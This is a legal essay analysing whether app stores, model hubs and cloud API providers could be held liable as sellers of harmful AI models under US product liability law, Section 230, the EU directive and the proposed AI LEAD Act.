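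Justice Boyd gave the best defense of the title rule in *Amazon.com Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan*, although he thought Amazon should lose. He dissented with one colleague because the ordinary meaning of "distributing or otherwise placing" in 1993 plainly covered Amazon's role. The older Texas cases had never relied on title, even though the sellers in them had held it. But he added that if he were free to develop judge-made law, he would probably require title, because it gives courts and businesses a clear line and makes results easier to predict. Busby had a related worry that under a looser test, which treated delivering a product as enough, every mail carrier might be a seller.

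The title rule has the advantage of predictability, while a control test leaves a company unsure of its position until a court has weighed the facts. But the title rule is most predictable for the company that writes the contract. A customer who buys a remote control cannot see or decide who owns it while it sits in the warehouse. A court could also exclude mail carriers without a title rule by requiring control over the whole transaction, which, as Boyd pointed out, Amazon has and carriers do not. Janger and Twerski's argument is more persuasive in states such as Maryland, where judges adopted Section 402A themselves, than in Texas, where courts must apply a statute.

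### Negligence without a defective product

Plaintiffs can avoid much of this dispute by alleging that Amazon itself was careless. In February 2026, the Supreme Court of Washington allowed such claims by the families of four people, aged 17 to 27, who died by suicide using sodium nitrite bought on Amazon. The families alleged that Amazon had known since 2018 that people were buying the chemical for this purpose and had kept selling it without restrictions. They also alleged that its recommendation system directed buyers to other products that could assist a suicide.

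An appeal court had dismissed the families' claims against Amazon, reasoning that suicide breaks the chain of causation. Whitener (2026), in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, held that suicide does not automatically break the chain, and that a jury must decide whether the deaths were a foreseeable result of selling the chemical. The case was at an early stage, so the court assumed the families' allegations were true. Justice González, concurring, saw no difference between recommending the products together online and putting them side by side on a shelf.

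The court did not analyze whether Amazon was a seller. Washington's statute allows negligence claims against a "product seller", and Whitener noted that the families asserted Amazon was one. She later wrote that "Amazon as a product seller has a legal duty" to take reasonable care, but she did not discuss title, control or the position of third-party vendors. This may be because Amazon owned and possessed the sodium nitrite it sent to two of the four, according to the allegations listed in Justice Mungia's concurrence. *Scott* therefore does not settle whether a marketplace is the seller of goods it never owned.

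In March, the Ninth Circuit's *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) followed *Scott* and revived similar claims by two more families. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts. The judges concluded that a plaintiff suing a seller for negligence in Washington does not have to show that the product was defective. They also let a failure-to-warn claim proceed, but did not discuss Section 230. The trial judge had held that Section 230 barred a separate claim that Amazon deliberately concealed the danger by deleting customers' warnings from its reviews, and the families did not challenge that ruling.

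This kind of claim is broader than strict liability because it does not require a defect, and sodium nitrite can be dangerous even when it is exactly what the label describes. But the families must prove that Amazon failed to take reasonable care, and their case depends heavily on what Amazon knew. A marketplace with no warning of a danger would be much harder to sue this way.

### The safety commission's orders

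In July 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees recalls of consumer goods, ruled unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 items that vendors had sold through Fulfilled by Amazon. The items included faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that violated flammability standards. In January 2025, the Commission ordered Amazon to notify buyers and provide refunds.

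Amazon argued that it was only a "third-party logistics provider", which the Consumer Product Safety Act exempts. The exemption covers businesses that solely receive, hold or transport goods and do not take title to them. Amazon did not take title, but the commission found that it did far more than store and move goods. In March 2025, Amazon sued in a federal court in Maryland to overturn the commission's orders, repeating this argument and challenging the commission's structure as unconstitutional.

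The orders concern Amazon's duty to help remove dangerous goods from people's homes, and they do not make Amazon liable to anyone for damages. A state court deciding who is a seller can draw on the commission's findings about Amazon's role, but it applies a different definition.

### App stores and payments

Like Amazon's marketplace, an app store usually lists other companies' products, takes the customer's money and keeps a commission. Federal litigation in California over casino-style games has tested whether Section 230 protects the payment part of that business. The plaintiffs had bought virtual chips in apps from Apple's and Google's stores and on Facebook. They alleged that the games were illegal gambling and that the companies profited by processing the payments and keeping about 30 percent.

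In 2022, Judge Edward Davila ruled that Section 230 protected the companies when they hosted and promoted the apps, but not when they processed payments for chips. When the companies again asked him to dismiss the case in September 2025, he kept to that distinction, reasoning that processing a payment is not publishing. He dismissed some of the state-law claims but allowed others to continue, and he permitted an immediate appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the Section 230 question was important.

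Davila's reasoning resembles the Third Circuit's in *Oberdorf*, which also treated taking payments and relaying orders as outside the publisher's role. But the casino plaintiffs are suing mainly under consumer protection law, to recover money they spent on allegedly unlawful games. Because these are not product liability claims, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that an app was defective or physically injured anyone, and Davila did not have to decide whether an app store is a seller. His ruling removes one possible defense for app stores but does not establish that they are strictly liable.

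### When software is a product

Strict liability also applies to an app only if the app is a product, and courts have disagreed about whether software is one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be one if it fails to do what its designers intended. But in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under the state's statute, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially.

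More recently, some judges have asked whether the feature that allegedly caused the harm is a product, rather than whether the whole program is. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took this approach in 2023 in litigation over children's use of social media. She compared individual functions, such as parental controls and age verification, with the features of physical goods, and distinguished them from the content users posted.

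A federal trial court in Florida applied a similar distinction to an AI application in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to simulated characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims.

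Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from ideas or expression within it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent content. A company can fix such flaws without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express. The line is harder to draw for a model's answers, because the developer's training choices shape what the chatbot writes. A complaint that a chatbot encourages dependence, for instance, concerns both the system's design and its words. Conway also declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

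### Google as a maker of a component

Character Technologies' founders had worked on language models at Google before leaving to start the company. Google did not own the startup, but Garcia alleged that Google's technology went into the app, and Conway allowed her to sue Google as a component-part manufacturer. A component's maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating it into the finished product and the combination causes the defect. The claim could proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into Character.AI. Conway also let her pursue a claim that Google had aided the startup's wrongdoing.

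The component theory against Google differs from the theory of liability applied to Amazon in Oberdorf and Bolger. Amazon was an intermediary between the vendor and the customer and had no part in making the collar or the battery, whereas Google allegedly contributed to the product's design. The component theory would apply in the same way if Google had never run an app store, and it doesn't help a plaintiff against a store that merely offered the finished app. Proof that a company supplied a general-purpose part is also not enough. If the part is sound, the plaintiff has to show that its maker took a substantial role in integrating it into the product that caused the harm.

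The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so these allegations were never tried. They did not disclose the terms. Conway's ruling is a trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

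## Applying the seller tests to app stores, model hubs and API providers

No court appears to have applied *Oberdorf* or *Bolger* to an AI distributor. The closest attempt is a footnote in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* about a hobbyist who downloads a free model, builds it into an application and offers it to the public. The model tells users where to find tall buildings, even users who have shown clear signs of suicidal intent. Ramakrishnan applies the three policies behind strict liability from *Loomis* and finds that safety and the sharing of costs do not support making the hobbyist liable, but that compensation might if injured people cannot reach the model's developer. A hobbyist has none of Amazon's size or contractual power, so this conclusion does not carry over to large companies, to which the Amazon cases can be applied only by analogy.

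### How models reach users

The developer of a chatbot app writes the app and usually runs the model on computers it owns or rents. The app store reviews the app before listing it. When someone buys a subscription through the store, the store takes the payment, keeps a commission and sends the developer the rest. The conversations pass between the user and the developer's computers, not through the store.

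Downloads from a model hub are usually free. The hub earns its money from other sources, such as paid storage and business accounts. Users run the weights on their own machines, where neither the hub nor the developer can see what they do.

Some API providers sell access to models that other companies developed, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. The provider keeps the weights on its own computers and bills each customer by usage. Many customers are businesses that build the model into their own products, so the person who gets hurt may never have dealt with the provider.

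A developer that sells access to its own model is the model's maker. If the model is a product, the ordinary rule from *Greenman* applies, and the Amazon cases are not needed.

The table compares typical arrangements for the three distributors on the points that mattered to the courts in *Oberdorf* and *Bolger*.

| | App store selling a chatbot subscription | Hub offering free weights | Cloud company selling another developer's model |
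|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Takes the payment and keeps a commission | None for the download | Bills the customer for use |
| Control of listings | Reviews apps before listing them | Sets rules, but developers upload models themselves | Chooses which models to offer |
| Contact with users | Has an account for each buyer, though the developer also deals with users in the app | Little, and often none after the download | Knows its customers, but often not the people who use their products |
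| Power to remove | Can delist the app and stop taking payments | Can delete the model's page | Can withdraw the model |
| Ability to recall | Partial, because the developer's service can keep running | None over copies that users have downloaded | Full over the copies it runs |
| Ability to spread costs | Good, through its commission | Poor, because downloads bring in no money | Good, through its usage fees |

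The cloud company looks most like a seller. Amazon objected in *Bolger* that it had not chosen to offer the battery, but a cloud company that selects a model, stores it and runs it for a fee could not make that objection. The app store's position is closer to Amazon's in *Oberdorf*. The store does not hold the model that causes the injury, but it collects the payment and can expel the developer. It also reviews each app, whereas Amazon did not vet its vendors' products.

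The seller tests are hardest to apply to model hubs. Unlike the auctioneer in *Musser*, a hub can have a continuing relationship with its suppliers. But the second test in *Loomis* requires a direct profit from the product, and a free download does not produce one.

Outside California, liability could depend heavily on the form of the transaction. Software users normally receive a license, not ownership, so often nobody in the chain passes title to them. A cloud company could still be a seller under the Texas title rule because, much like a lessor, it charges for the use of a model it holds. An app store that arranges a license between a developer and a user looks more like Amazon in *McMillan*, where Amazon won. Ohio's test of control over the product would also put the cloud company at greater risk than the store.

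### Spreading the cost

Some invented figures show why payment matters. Suppose that defects in the chatbots sold through an app store cause four serious injuries a year, with average compensation of $3 million. The expected cost is $12 million a year. If the store sells 2 million subscriptions at $120 a year, the cost is $6 per subscription. A store with a 30 percent commission collects $36 from each one, so it could pay the $6 from its commission or raise the price by 5 percent to cover it.

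Suppose that a hub gives away similar models, with 2 million downloads and the same injuries. The cost is still $6 per download, but there is no payment to add it to. If the hub has 50,000 business customers, each would have to pay $240 a year, including those that never use the models that cause the injuries. The hub could start charging for downloads, but where the license allows copying, users could get the same file elsewhere. The number of downloads is also a poor measure of risk, since one copy may serve a single hobbyist or an application with a million users.

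Averages also hide differences between apps. Suppose that companion chatbots make up a tenth of the store's subscriptions but cause three-quarters of the injury costs. If the store can charge developers according to risk, it recovers $45 a year on each companion subscription and about $1.67 on each of the others. If it cannot tell the apps apart, it recovers $6 on every subscription, and developers of safer apps subsidize developers of riskier ones.

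Small developers have the most to fear from treating app stores as sellers, because a store might respond by requiring insurance or testing that they cannot afford. Goldman, in *California Court Holds Amazon Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items Amazon Didn't Fulfill*, predicted that Amazon's response to *Loomis* would "likely shake up the industry". Judge Scirica expressed a similar worry in *Oberdorf*.

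Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, accept that liability can have such chilling effects. After Congress allowed some sex-trafficking lawsuits against websites, certain platforms removed lawful sexual content as well as illegal content. They treat this as a reason to design liability carefully rather than rule it out. For explicit videos, they suggest making a platform liable only after a participant has notified it, and they are open to damages below full compensation where the risk of chilling effects is high. A notice rule would suit a hub, which cannot test every upload but can delete a model after a credible report. The rule would not help the first person injured, and deleting the model would not remove copies that users already have.

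### When the developer is bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, providing a real case for testing whether a distributor may be the only business available to compensate an injured person. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had agreed earlier in the year to settle five cases, including Megan Garcia's, and reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

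The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to the court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such terms generally let a buyer take over a business without its old debts. In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a license to some of the intellectual property and certain legal claims for $20 million. The court still has to approve both sales, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists hearings on December 7 and 8.

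If the court approves those terms, someone the app injured before the sale may be able to recover only from the money raised in the bankruptcy, in competition with other creditors, and that money might not cover the whole claim. An app store that sold the subscription would still be in business and able to pay. Traynor's reasoning on compensation in *Vandermark*, and Justice Guerrero's in *Bolger*, would therefore favor making the store liable.

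The *Oberdorf* majority's reasoning helps plaintiffs less. Judge Roth counted this factor against Amazon because its rules allowed vendors to hide from customers, but no app store hid Character Technologies, and several families found the company, sued it and settled. The bankruptcy would hardly matter to Judge Scirica, who thought the factor concerned who is legally responsible, not who can pay. An app store would not necessarily be the only solvent defendant, since Garcia had also sued Google. The factor could be stronger against a hub that lets people upload models under pseudonyms. Someone injured by such a model might not be able to identify its developer, much as Heather Oberdorf could not find The Furry Gang.

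Spier and Van Loo also think the case for platform liability is stronger when the wrongdoer cannot pay. They give the example of Alex Jones, who spread the lie that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax on social media. The victims' families won more than $1.4 billion from Jones and his company, but after both declared bankruptcy, he reportedly offered $5.5 million a year for ten years, a total of about 4 percent of the award. Spier and Van Loo would make platforms liable for the harm such a defendant cannot pay for. This would give an app store a reason to check whether a developer has insurance before listing a risky app.

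### Is access to a model a product?

The seller tests matter for strict liability only if the model or app is a product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should stop asking whether software is tangible and ask whether the reasons for product liability apply to it. The main reason, in her view, is that a company can supply the same software to huge numbers of people and expose them all to the same risk. On this approach, ChatGPT is a product because everyone starts with the same system, while an AI agent trained on one law firm's documents may be closer to a service.

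Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeal court that treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025, but also a California trial court that held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products. *Bolger* and *Loomis* are also California cases, so a plaintiff there could have the best available precedent on who is a seller and still lose because the software is not a product. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), Google argued in May 2026 that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, in a suit by a father over his son's suicide.

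Cloud companies look most like sellers because they run the model themselves, but for the same reason they can also argue that they provide a service rather than a product. This argument would fail under Sharkey's approach when thousands of customers use an identical model, but a court that still relies on tangibility might accept it. A downloaded file of weights is easier to describe as a product, although the hub that supplies it looks less like a seller.

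### Free, altered and untestable models

A business can be a seller without charging, as the Texas decisions on free samples show. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably covers a developer that releases weights for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not one without a commercial motive. A hub's motive may differ from the developer's. If the hub offers free downloads to attract paying customers, a plaintiff could compare the downloads to free samples. The comparison is imperfect because a company normally gives away samples to sell more of the same product, while the hub sells storage or computing.

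Section 402A also requires that the product reach the user without substantial change, but developers often retrain downloaded weights for a new purpose. Bot Mutiny, citing the outlet 404 Media, reports that Character Technologies moved to further training of open-weight models, instead of developing its own, to save money. If a hub supplied the original weights, it supplied a component at most, and a plaintiff would have to show whether the defect was in those weights or came from the later training.

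Sharkey argues that later changes do not always excuse the original supplier. She relies on a US Supreme Court case, *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the maker of bare-metal turbines could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added. By analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to warn users or add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining the model on images of child abuse. Her argument is about manufacturers, and it fits a hub less well because a hub has usually not studied how the model works or how users are likely to change it.

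Distributors may also be unable to find a defect, which weakens the claim that liability would make products safer, though it is not a complete defense to strict liability. An app store can check whether a chatbot verifies users' ages, a feature that Garcia alleged Character.AI lacked. It cannot easily discover that the model encourages self-harm after months of conversation. In that respect the store resembles the used-machinery dealer in Justice Wiley's *Loomis* opinion. If courts look for the cheapest cost avoider, as Sharkey proposes, that party may be the store for the missing age check and the developer for the harmful conversation.

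### Section 230 and AI output

When a cloud company's computers generate an answer, a plaintiff can argue that the company helped create it and so falls outside Section 230. The company would reply that the answer came from the developer's model and the user's prompt. The law is unsettled on this point. An app store has a better claim that a chatbot's answers are someone else's information, since the developer's service produces them. However, both *Oberdorf* and *Bolger* allowed claims about Amazon's part in distributing a product, and a plaintiff would try to describe the store's role the same way.

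The appeal over casino-style games could change how much this distinction helps. Apple (2026) argues in its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit that processing payments for third-party apps is part of publishing them, and that the plaintiffs' theory would force it to monitor the apps' content. If Apple wins, app stores could use Section 230 even against claims based on the money they collect.

Model hubs have the most natural Section 230 defense, because they host files that other people upload and take no payment for downloads. In July 2026, a federal judge in San Jose accepted Apple's Section 230 defense in a suit over child sexual abuse material (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). That case concerned Apple's hosting of users' files, which resembles what a hub does. But model weights are also working software, and a plaintiff would argue that the injury came from running the model rather than from reading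 anything the hub published.

### Strict liability or negligence

Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree about how liability affects safety research. Sharkey argues that the threat of lawsuits makes companies study their products after release, as it does with drug makers, and that regulators can then use what the companies learn. Ramakrishnan fears that developers may prefer not to look for dangers, because finding one creates evidence for a future plaintiff. He admits that negligence law has this problem too, but thinks that strict liability makes it worse.

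His example is a developer choosing between releasing a model's weights and selling access to it. If a criminal uses a downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used, whereas an API provider can keep records of use. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release. A court can count that choice against the developer under negligence law. Under strict liability, the claim doesn't depend on carelessness, so the developer benefits from the missing evidence without having the choice held against it.

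This is a good argument for keeping negligence claims available, but not for excluding strict liability. A plaintiff can often bring both claims, and Ramakrishnan himself is open to strict liability for some especially alarming behavior by models. Negligence also fits some distributors better than others. A hub that ignored repeated reports about a model would be easier to hold liable for negligence than an app store that had no warning.

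### The European rules and the AI LEAD Act

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, including AI systems, whether people download it or use it over a network. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

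The directive also ranks the possible defendants, starting with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative, or, if there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the goods. Amazon's warehouse role in *Bolger* would therefore matter under the directive. Other distributors are liable only if no such business in the EU can be found and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month of a request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if it presents a product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, was providing it.

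An app store can often avoid liability in Europe by making clear who the developer is and keeping good records. The store does not become liable if the developer goes bankrupt, although member states may set up schemes to compensate people whom an insolvent company cannot pay.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. It would make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. It would also cover financial and reputational injury, which strict product liability generally excludes.

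The bill covers "developers" and "deployers" but has no category for sellers or distributors. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or others. Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify or deliberately misuse the system. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would reduce the problem that Angela Bolger had with companies abroad.

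Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a cloud company that runs another developer's model for customers would probably be a deployer, because it operates the model. A hub that only stores weights, or an app store that only lists and bills for an app, probably would not be, so the bill would give no federal claim against a store that sold a bankrupt developer's chatbot. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* page lists no action on the bill after it was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Even if Congress passed it, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so app stores and hubs would still face the states' different definitions of a seller.
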